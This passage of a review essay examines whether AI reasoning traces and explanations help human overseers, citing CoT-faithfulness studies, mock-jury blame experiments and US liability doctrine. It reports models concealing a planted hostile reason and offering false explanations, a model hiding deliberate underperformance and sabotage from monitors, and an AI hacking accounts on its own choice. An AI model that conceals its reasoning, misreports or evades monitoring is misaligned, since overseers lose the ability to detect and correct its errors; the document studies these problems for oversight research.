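The gap between the two methods is largest in the cases involving the professor. In 883 of these cases, the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened twice. The two methods agreed in 56.5% of the cases, compared with the 53.7% expected by chance.

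Young attributes the gap to the difference between mentioning a hint and reporting dependence on it. Any reference to the professor counts as a mention, but a trace reports dependence only if it presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A trace that includes the opinion, then works through the chemistry and arrives at the professor's answer, mentions the hint but gives the chemistry as the reason.

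An overseer trying to catch errors may only need the trace to mention a fact that could have influenced the answer. A radiologist who reads in the trace that the referring doctor suspects pneumonia has reason to wonder whether the remark swayed the model, whatever reasons the trace then gives. Baum and colleagues, who make the philosophical case for explanations, want them to state which facts the system relied on and how heavily, so for them a passing mention of April's university would not make Herbert responsible for discrimination. Traces can therefore mention such facts often and still fall short of that standard.

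All three figures are uncertain. Young had nobody label cases by hand, so there is no independent standard for judging which method is right. The panel was given at most 4,000 characters of each trace, so it may have missed later acknowledgements. The 74.4% figure is also doubtful because the paper's separate word-pattern rates for the five hints average about 82%.

### What reaches the user

Many users never see the trace. In a third paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. This time the count covered 10,506 cases, including those with reordered options.

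| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A person with the full trace could have found such words in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for a person who had only the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, such words appeared in 93.0% of traces but in none of the 819 answers.

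The true difference may be smaller, because some of the search terms are ordinary words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", that could appear by chance in a trace of several thousand words. Young also warns that the search misses paraphrases. But the insulin case shows the same kind of omission, and that one would have mattered to a doctor.

Palod and colleagues noted that users of the best-known commercial models see at most a summary of the trace. The Redwood replication had to score Anthropic's newest models and all the GPT and Gemini models on summaries, so these models' rates are not directly comparable with those for full traces. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often, but their summaries rarely acknowledged doing so. Outsiders cannot tell whether the hint was missing from the trace or was lost in the summary. A hospital overseer likewise cannot tell,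 for any output, whether something missing from the summary was also missing from the trace.

All 30 models in the replication acknowledged the hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because models sometimes solved a question on a second try without needing the hint. Excluding questions that a model could solve on its own reduced the gap to 19 points. Traces may therefore be somewhat more likely to mention outside influence when it causes an error, which is a more encouraging result for overseers.

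### Asking the model afterwards

An overseer who doubts an answer may ask the model to explain it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such explanations by writing a reason into the models' reasoning traces. They gave three models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. When the researchers left the traces unaltered, each list nearly always included a particular item, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists.

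They then started the trace with an instruction to leave that item out, and the model continued as though it had written the text itself. One version gave a mild reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The other gave a hostile reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Afterwards, they asked why the item was missing.

| Model | Reason planted | Item still listed | Reason disclosed when asked |
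|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hostile | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Hostile | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hostile | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The planted text clearly affected the lists, but when asked about the omission, the models usually gave another reason, such as covering a variety of fields.

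The disclosure rates seem to include lists that still contained the item, where there was no omission to explain. Excluding those lists could raise DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate to as much as 63% for mild reasons, but only to about 7% for hostile ones. The finding is therefore well supported for hostile reasons and less so for mild ones.

The experiment supports reading the trace over asking for an explanation later, because the trace contained the reason for the omission and the later explanation usually did not. It does not show that a trace contains everything that matters, since Hao and colleagues tested only the effect of text they had inserted into the trace.

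### Developers' reports on newer models

Anthropic has stopped using the hint test in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In passages that the Redwood replication quotes, the company explained that recent models seldom use the hints, which leaves too few cases to score. The replication disputes this because every Claude model it covered still followed some wrong hints, and the recent Claude Fable 5 did so most often. Its author describes the work as modest in rigour and gives its basic conclusions about an 85% chance of being right.

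OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports lower monitorability than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's trace. Astra can control its trace better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes sabotage.

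The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests with such instructions, which few overseers will encounter at work. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card that reports a decline on OpenAI's standard tests as well. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. So a model can behave better while its traces become less useful for finding the misbehaviour that remains.

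### When an unfaithful trace is still informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks critics have concluded too much from low acknowledgement rates. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that a trace is more a scratchpad than a report, and that a model uses it for work it cannot do without writing out steps. A model can use the hints in the usual test, such as "the answer is A", without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect them in the trace. But a model that needs several steps to use a clue has to write at least some of them out.

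METR tested whether reasoning traces report what drove a model's answer by adding clues to mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. One hid the answer in a formula that required counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. If the model solved a problem once it had a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR collected 21,272 traces in which the model could not have understood the clue without written reasoning. Only three plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than acknowledgement, because a trace that shows the steps can meet it while giving a false account of where they came from. In METR's example, a trace works out 7 + 8 × 2 but attributes the sum to a dream. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, models often failed even with complex clues.

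METR also had another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem and the trace and decide whether the solver had used a clue. The model correctly identified 99.3% of the cases with a clue and 96.2% of those without one. Surprisingly, it did about as well with clues that took no work to understand, presumably because the problems were so hard that a trace without a real solution looked suspicious.

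The usefulness of such a detector would depend on how common the problem is. If 100 of 10,000 outputs relied on a hidden clue, it would flag about 99 of them and 376 others that did not, so roughly one flag in five would be right. The detector would therefore be a good way to select outputs for closer review, but a flag would be a poor reason to reject an output.

METR's argument is strongest for tasks that require a model to plan or calculate at length, such as a long proof or an elaborate act of sabotage. OpenAI's report on Astra is consistent with this, as it found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text and suggests that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

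Many oversight tasks are of that simpler kind. A model can favour the diagnosis in a doctor's note, or mark April down because of her university, without writing out any steps. A reader could not detect this from a missing derivation either, since a plausible argument for pneumonia is easy to write whether or not it drove the answer. Similarly, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that the trace mattered for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions.

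Two features of the experiment may have made the traces more revealing than usual. METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and accepts that this could have led them to mention the clues more often. The reader was also a language model with a carefully tuned prompt, whereas people reading traces in the experiment by Levy and colleagues did little better than chance at picking out the sentences that mattered.

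### What a careful reader can be expected to find

An overseer cannot find the decisive factor in a trace that omits it, however carefully they read. Young's word counts give a rough upper limit on how often an overseer could find signs of a planted hint. Of 100 errors caused by such a hint, a perfectly attentive person could have found a sign of it in 88 by reading the full traces, but in only 33 by reading the final answers. Real overseers would find fewer, because they do not know what to look for.

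Overseers may still catch the error without relying on the trace. A doctor who knows that a competent patient may refuse treatment would reject the court order in the insulin case. A radiologist can compare the scan with an earlier one. These checks test the answer itself, so they work even when the trace is misleading.

A faithful trace does not guarantee a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared how strongly each step in a trace influenced what followed with how much logical support the step gave it. The paper counted influence without logical support as unfaithfulness. Unfaithfulness was associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was correct.

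Low faithfulness therefore makes it less reasonable to expect overseers to catch errors by reading traces, but it does not by itself show that blame shifts to them. An incomplete trace could even help an overseer's defence. If the record shows that the trace never mentioned the referring doctor's remark, the radiologist can argue that reading the trace more closely would have made no difference.

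That defence depends on which text the overseer saw. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra covers full traces, while a hospital that uses a commercial model typically gets a summary. If a patient is later harmed, the full trace might contain a clear warning that never appeared on the radiologist's screen. That warning would show what the developer could have detected, but it would not be evidence that the radiologist overlooked anything.

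## Experiments on whom people blame

The radiologist who saw only a summary has a fair defence, but jurors may not accept it. Experiments can show when people actually blame someone, whether or not the blame is deserved. Researchers usually give participants a short story about a harm, change one detail for some of them, and compare the judgements. In the few experiments that varied the explanation, observers did not blame the people in charge more just because the AI had given one. Mock jurors have reacted much more strongly to whether a doctor overruled the AI.

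### Adding an explanation to the story

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha asked 1,153 US residents whom they blamed for harm from AI systems that did or did not explain their decisions. Lima and Grgić-Hlača had warned a year earlier that explanations could lead to scapegoating.

Lima and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, a company's AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's AI system decides that Taylor's case is not urgent, despite symptoms of a heart attack or, in some versions, kidney failure. Participants received no explanation, an ordinary one (too little experience, or no earlier illnesses) or a discriminatory one, such as Taylor being a woman. They then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and its user deserved. Lima and colleagues use "user" to mean the company or the hospital, so their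 results are about deployers, not individual overseers.

Ordinary explanations did not significantly change how much participants blamed anyone. About 770 participants read either an ordinary explanation or none. By a rough calculation, a sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so any effect is probably small.

Discriminatory explanations raised blame for the developer most and for the deployer less. Blame for the AI system hardly changed. In these stories, a discriminatory explanation reveals discrimination that observers would otherwise have had no reason to suspect, and it also suggests that the hospital could have known. The experiments cannot separate these two effects. If the second matters, the extra blame may be fair, since an explanation that openly cites a patient's sex gives a hospital a good chance to notice the problem.

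How much participants blamed the deployer depended more on the outcome than on the explanation. In the hospital stories, Taylor waits eight hours and then either receives medication or dies. Participants blamed the hospital more when Taylor died, although it had made the same choices in both versions. An overseer would probably also be blamed more for missing a tumour that kills the patient than for missing one that a colleague catches in time.

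Nobody in these stories reviews the AI's decision. When participants explained how much they blamed the AI system, about a fifth of those whose answers the researchers could classify wrote that a person should oversee it or that its user was at fault. These participants blamed the company or hospital almost half a point more than others did on a seven-point scale.

By contrast, Kim and Hinds found in 2006 that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake, according to Lima and colleagues. Such an explanation may reduce blame on the user by showing that the machine was at fault. The result may not apply to a heat map or a reasoning trace, because the overseer receives it before the harm and could still act on it.

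### Judging one's own mistake

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues put participants in the overseer's position. They had 410 people decide which mushrooms to pick from 15 photographs, with advice from an AI app. For about half of them, the app also highlighted the parts of the photograph that had influenced it and showed example pictures. Afterwards, everyone imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous.

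People who had seen explanations blamed the AI less, averaging 3.72 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.15 for those who had not. They blamed themselves slightly more (5.53 compared with 5.34), but not significantly. A second experiment with 501 people tested three kinds of explanation separately and did not replicate the first finding. None of the three significantly changed how much people blamed the AI or themselves.

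The experiments may have missed a small effect on self-blame. In each, people who received explanations blamed themselves about 0.19 points more on average. Assuming the groups in the second experiment were of equal size, combining the two gives an increase of about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.28. This is weak evidence for the critics' claim.

Mara and colleagues interpret their results with the path model of blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and others proposed in 2014. In this model, when nobody intended a harm, people ask whether someone helped to cause it, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. A mock-juror experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* supports the model. Participants answered these questions about each party to an accident and divided the fault among the parties. When one party ranked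 above another on the questions, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with the 58% expected if the shares were shuffled at random.

On this model, an explanation could raise blame by making observers think the overseer could have caught the error. The mushroom pickers who thought they could have recognised the app's mistake blamed themselves more, but the correlation was only 0.17. On average, participants leaned slightly towards thinking they could not have recognised it, but they still blamed themselves about as much as they blamed the AI, and more than they blamed its developers.

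That isn't necessarily a mistake in reasoning. One participant wrote that they could have asked an expert to look at the mushroom, which would have prevented the poisoning no matter what the app displayed. A radiologist who could have ordered another scan might reason the same way.

The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* varied how much freedom overseers had. Its 274 participants watched videos from a self-flying delivery drone and took over in ten emergencies. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen listed six actions, but only six, four, two or one of them were available, and a simulated AI system greyed out any others as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

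Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, although none of them could have prevented the final crash. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on having a choice, whether or not it could change the outcome. Participants with one action could technically refuse it, but participants rejected all available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

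People's feelings about their own mistakes don't reliably predict the outcome of a lawsuit, because those feelings depend partly on how conscientious they are. A conscientious radiologist, for example, may feel guilty about an error that no jury would punish.

### A missed brain bleed

Mock-jury experiments come closer to the radiologist's legal position. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes one that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025. They asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The patient's injury was the same in every version, but the AI's role varied.

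| What jurors read about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist did not | nearly 75% |

The critics worry mainly about the second situation, in which the AI is wrong and the overseer goes along with it. In that situation, jurors sided with the patient slightly less often than when the radiologist had worked alone. Having an AI tool did not increase the blame placed on this radiologist, and may even have provided an excuse.

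The penalty fell on the radiologist who disagreed with a correct finding. Part of it may be fair, because a correct alert makes a bleed easier to find. How fair it is depends on how often the tool raises false alarms. If nine alerts in ten are false, a radiologist has good reason to dismiss many of them, and a juror who knows only about the one correct alert will judge too harshly.

Error rates help jurors with this problem. In the third version, jurors learned how often the tool misses a bleed in scans it marks as clear. Nothing else had changed, so this error rate alone caused the fall from 50% to about 33%. Some jurors apparently concluded from it that even a good system misses such bleeds. Bernstein thinks people otherwise treat AI as "magic" and assume it is always right.

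In a follow-up experiment, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues kept the AI's finding the same and changed the radiologist's routine (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, *Nature Health*). The AI correctly marks a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient receives a blood thinner and suffers permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, with the AI's result already displayed. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the AI and then again with it.

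Among jurors told of one reading, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told of two. The difference was about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Two readings lowered the radiologist's risk to about the level the earlier experiment found for a radiologist without AI, although the two experiments had different participants.

Both radiologists had the same alert and made the same mistake. The jurors may have thought that the second radiologist had taken more care, or that looking at the scan twice made the mistake more understandable. The cognitive forcing experiments suggest that a first reading without the tool could also help radiologists catch errors, so the practice that drew less blame may also improve oversight. But the extra reading takes time, and Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* points out that efficiency is one of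 the main reasons for buying such tools. A hospital schedule that leaves no time for a first reading can therefore hurt the radiologist's chances in court.

The study also leaves open whether a second reading would protect a radiologist who agrees with a wrong AI result (AJMC, 2026). A jury might think that someone who had already read the scan alone should have known better than to agree.

### Following and overruling advice on treatment

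Jurors may also judge doctors by whether they follow AI advice on treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Excluding people who had misunderstood the story left 1,356 answers.

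*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, while in the United States a lay jury usually decides. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient actually received.

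| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The 6.07 corrects an evident misprint of 60.07 in the paper.)

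In 2020, US adults rated a doctor's decision 1.22 points more reasonable when it matched the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice therefore seemed more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against that advice.

Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI was wrong in both versions that participants rated as most reasonable. When the doctor overruled the AI, its advice had been right for the patient. Like the brain-bleed experiments, this one suggests that people forgive a doctor more readily for accepting wrong advice than for rejecting right advice.

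Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the pattern is stable over time, because US adults again rated the doctor who accepted standard advice highest and the one who rejected it lowest. But the effect of the AI's agreement shrank from 1.22 points to 0.42. A slight change in the wording of the question may explain part of the drop, and people may also have become less impressed by AI. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein says that public views of AI and their effect on human liability are changing quickly. Results from 2020, or even 2023, may therefore be a poor guide to what a jury would decide now.

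Both papers also conclude that participants found accepting and rejecting advice to give the high dose about equally reasonable. Their standard for equivalence allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation, which is generous given that the AI's agreement had an average effect of only about a quarter of a standard deviation on US adults in 2023. In 2020, participants rated accepting the high dose significantly higher than rejecting it, by 5.09 to 4.55.

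The German doctors judged their fictional colleague more leniently than US adults did, by about two thirds of a point. They were also hardest on the doctor who rejected standard advice. A system that relies on experts' judgements may therefore be more lenient towards overseers in general but still favour those who follow the AI.

These incentives could make oversight worse. In the Radiology Business report, Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird says that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong, "this will be used against you". Fear of a lawsuit alone might lead a radiologist to accept a doubtful AI finding. That would raise both H and F (acceptance of right and of wrong outputs) without improving discrimination.

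Following an AI's advice may protect a person from blame slightly less than following a human's. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compared people who had followed one or the other when deciding whether to act selfishly. Observers shifted more responsibility to the adviser when the adviser was human, but the difference was only about two points (averages of 38 and 36), and observers did not punish the two groups differently.

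### Who else could take the blame

The jury experiments with doctors each have one defendant, a radiologist or an oncologist, so participants cannot say that most of the fault lies with the hospital or the developer. Including these other parties can change the result.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people read about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. When the user had told it to hack, participants gave the user an average of 86.7 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47.4. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack, the AI got 73.7 and the user 49.7. When the story also included the developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but not the AI. Jurors might likewise blame a radiologist less if they are also considering the company that trained the AI tool.

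Unlike these participants, a court cannot hold an AI system at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested how people reassign the AI's share of the fault. Its 199 participants first divided the fault for accidents among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI, then did so again after learning that the AI could not bear any. In the first round, 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault.

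Three participants started with the same shares of blame in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. In the second round, one participant moved the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and cut the deployer's to 30%.

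In 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the fault went to the user or the victim rather than the deployer. Most of this could be rescaling, like the second participant's. In 27% of cases, the user or the victim received more of the fault than rescaling would explain, and the deployer received less.

The users in these accidents gave the AI instructions but did not have the job of reviewing its work, so the result may not apply to overseers. If it does, a radiologist who reviews an AI's output might also be blamed for the AI's share of the fault. An explanation from the AI could increase that blame by making the radiologist look better informed, but none of the participants read about a case that included one.

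### The experiment that is missing

The jury studies show that blame depends on an AI's finding, its error rate and the routine for using it. None of them varies whether the overseer received an explanation or how useful it was. The experiments give the error rates to jurors but do not test whether it would matter if the radiologist had known them at the time.

The factors these studies did vary are also not a safe guide to the result. A heat map on a wrong finding might make jurors harsher through hindsight, or it might equally make them more lenient, because following advice that comes with a plausible reason looks sensible. The preference for doctors who go along with AI suggests more lenient judgments, while self-blame among the mushroom pickers points slightly towards harsher ones.

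A direct test for a blame shift needs two stages that use the same errors and the same explanations.

In the first stage, radiologists would review an AI tool's findings, some of them wrong, at the pace of an ordinary working day. The researchers would randomly choose which radiologists also saw an explanation, then compare H and F with and without it. They would also count how many competent radiologists missed each error.

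In the second stage, mock jurors would read about a radiologist who accepted one of these wrong findings and missed a tumour. Each juror would read one of four versions of the case, all with the same scan, workload and harm.

| Version | On the radiologist's screen | What jurors learn about other radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| A | The finding alone | Nothing |
| B | The finding and an explanation that gives no sign of the error | Nothing |
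| C | The finding and an explanation that reveals the error | Nothing |
| D | Same as B | How many missed the error with this explanation in the first stage |

Blame has shifted if jurors blame the radiologist more in B than in A and the first stage shows that the explanation in B helped nobody. More blame in C than in A could be fair, provided that radiologists in the first stage caught the error more often with the explanation. If jurors assign equal blame in B and C, they are reacting to the presence of an explanation and not to its usefulness.

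The remedy tested in Version D is to tell jurors that 80 of 100 radiologists missed the tumour when shown the same heat map. This might make jurors more lenient, as learning an AI's error rate did. For an overseer in court, the radiologists' miss rate would be more relevant than the tool's general accuracy, because it describes what a competent person could do with the information on the screen.

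Jurors should give a verdict on the radiologist and also divide the fault among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer. They should then say whether the radiologist could have noticed the error. The path model predicts that an explanation raises blame only if it changes that answer. For language models, a further version could keep the explanation in the system's records but off the screen, to test whether jurors hold overseers responsible for the contents of a reasoning trace they never saw.

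The second stage would need about 390 jurors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in verdicts against the radiologist. The experiment on single and double readings had about 140 people in each group, which is enough to detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more. If the researchers want to conclude that an explanation makes no difference, they should also decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none, and set that limit below half a standard deviation.

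The mushroom experiments come closest to this design. The same participants used the explanations and then judged a mistake, and Mara and colleagues published the explanations' effects on participants' decisions in separate papers. Linking the two sets of results could show whether explanations that failed to help still increased self-blame, but not how outsiders would judge the participants. Also, all participants imagined the same poisoning, whatever mushrooms they had picked.

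Even the full experiment would simplify what happens in court. A patient's lawyer would show the jury the heat map more than once, and the defence would call an expert to explain why it was no help. Tobia and colleagues suggest studying whether opposing experts change the verdict, since jurors might defer to the one who favours the AI. If an explanation were in evidence, the experts would also disagree about what the radiologist should have seen in it.

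## United States law on warned and expert users

Mock jurors can blame anyone in a story, but a court can impose liability only on someone who broke a legal duty. Under several American rules, one party can meet its duty by informing another who is competent to judge. These rules developed around drugs, chemicals and machinery, and lawyers are now working out how they apply to AI. If informing the overseer protects a developer from part of a lawsuit, the injured person has more reason to sue the overseer.

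### The learned intermediary doctrine

Manufacturers normally have to warn users about product dangers they would not otherwise know of. Prescription drugs and many medical devices fall under an exception, the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the physician. *A New Intermediary* (2025), an article by the law firm Winston & Strawn, gives three reasons for the doctrine: physicians have the knowledge to weigh a drug's risks and benefits, they deal directly with patients, and they are best placed to turn a general warning into personal advice.

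Suppose a patient has a stroke caused by a drug and sues the maker because nobody told her about the risk. If the information for physicians described the risk clearly, her claim fails, even though she never saw that information. To hold her physician liable, she would have to prove separately that the physician was careless, perhaps in prescribing the drug to someone with her medical history. The doctrine does not add to the physician's duty of care, but it can leave the physician as the main person to sue.

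Winston & Strawn cite *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974) for the rule, but the case also shows the rule's limits. A baby in Texas caught polio after a nurse at a public clinic gave her an oral vaccine. The package insert mentioned this rare risk, but nobody told the parents. A federal appeals court held Wyeth liable because the company had reason to know that such clinics gave the vaccine without a physician weighing the risk for each child. By the same logic, the doctrine should not protect an AI developer that knows its customers leave overseers no time for individual judgement.

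The law firm Winston & Strawn thinks drug makers can keep relying on the learned intermediary doctrine when physicians use AI. It thinks the case for the doctrine is stronger when the physician and the AI agree, but only if the physician reached the conclusion independently. The firm also asks whether an AI system that advises patients directly could count as the intermediary. If so, drug makers might have to publish their warnings in a form that AI systems can process.

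When the product is the AI tool itself, the radiologist would be the intermediary, and the reasons for the doctrine fit less well because radiologists are trained to understand lungs rather than how a model goes wrong. Duffourc and Gerke (2024) point out in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* that users who cannot understand how a system reached a recommendation may find it difficult or even impossible to recognise its errors.

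A developer can still give a useful warning, such as "This tool often misses tumours behind the heart". A radiologist would know from this where to look again, but not from "AI can make mistakes". Only an adequate warning protects the developer, so evidence that competent physicians could not use the information on the screen should count against the developer.

### The sophisticated user defence

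A maker can also avoid liability without giving any warning if users already knew of the danger or should have known of it from their training. Lawyers call this the sophisticated user defence. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued an equipment maker for not warning him about a toxic gas that forms when a torch heats refrigerant left in a pipe. He claimed the gas had given him lung disease. The California Supreme Court ruled against him because technicians with his certification should have known about the gas, even if he personally did not.

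The usual justification is that warning experts about dangers they already know prevents no accidents, and that a label crowded with familiar dangers draws attention away from unfamiliar ones. A manufacturer also cannot practically find out what each user knows, so the California court looked at the user's trade as a whole.

The defence covers only dangers that such users know or should know about, and its details vary by state. It is also hard to apply in medicine, because the expert user is the radiologist and the injured person is the patient. California has a related rule for suppliers who sell to a knowledgeable intermediary. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the state's Supreme Court required the supplier to show that it had actually and reasonably relied on the intermediary to pass on the warning.

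*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) concludes that a seller's need to warn buyers about an AI system's limitations depends on knowledge rather than on regulatory approval. One of its examples is cybersecurity, where knowledge of weaknesses and fixes changes daily. A security specialist should know that a system trained last month may miss a weakness found yesterday, so a seller could plausibly argue that no warning was necessary.

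The argument is weaker for errors specific to one product. Every radiologist should know that AI tools miss some tumours. But if a software update makes one tool worse at finding tumours in patients with scarred lungs, the developer may be the only one who could know. The developer might reply that the heat map revealed the problem on each scan. If most radiologists still missed the error with the map in front of them, it would be hard to argue that their profession should have known.

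### Claims about the design

Makers can use both doctrines to defend against claims that they failed to warn. A patient can also claim that the product's design was defective, which in many states requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law, states that warnings do not substitute for a reasonably safe design. Courts often apply special, stricter tests to the design of prescription drugs and devices.

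Suppose the tool in the invented X-ray case had given the tumour a score of 47 and hidden it because the threshold was 50. Even if the developer had told every radiologist about the threshold, the patient could still argue that a safer tool would have marked findings between 40 and 50 in a different colour.

Such a claim faces other obstacles. Courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product. Duffourc and Gerke expect gaps in liability where an opaque system causes an injury although it worked as designed and its maker followed the safety rules. They write that an injury involving a transparent system can be traced to the manufacturer, the healthcare provider or both. An explanation could therefore increase an overseer's exposure to liability by helping the patient prove who was at fault, but it could also help the patient prove a fault in the design.

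### Medical software outside device regulation

Congress adopted similar reasoning for medical software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out, the act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation as a device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software has to meet all four of its criteria:

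1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional or give them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
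4. Its purpose is to enable the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when they decide about a patient.

The tool in the X-ray case fails the first criterion because it analyses an image, and adding a heat map would not change that. A program that reads the radiologist's written report and the patient's blood results, then lists possible diagnoses, could qualify. Whether the FDA regulates that program may depend on its explanation. In *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the law firm Katten tells developers that their software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options, and makes its reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate.

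The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on January 6, 2026, and replaced that version on January 29. The guidance is not binding. According to the transcript of the later version in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by providing:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, and how to obtain it
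- a plain-language account of how it works, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

Developers may choose another approach if it enables independent review. The FDA wants the most relevant information to come first, to avoid overloading the professional, and says that some developers may need to test whether users can use the information they receive.

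These recommendations call for more information than a heat map provides. A physician who learns that the developer tested the software only on adults has a concrete reason to doubt its advice about a child. A language model's reasoning trace would be a poor substitute for this information, since it can look like a reviewable basis for the answer while omitting what led to it. The law firm Covington notes that the January 6 version did not address how chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria.

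The FDA believes software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can fall outside device oversight, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead a physician to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because no alert appeared. The FDA considers this bias worse when there is no time to weigh other information.

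Companies and their lawyers dispute this part of the guidance. In 2022 the FDA excluded urgent decisions under the third criterion, and Covington reports that critics found no basis for this in the statute. The FDA has since moved the exclusion to the fourth criterion, but this changed little in practice, and the agency still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA cites only one article to support its concern about automation bias, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute.

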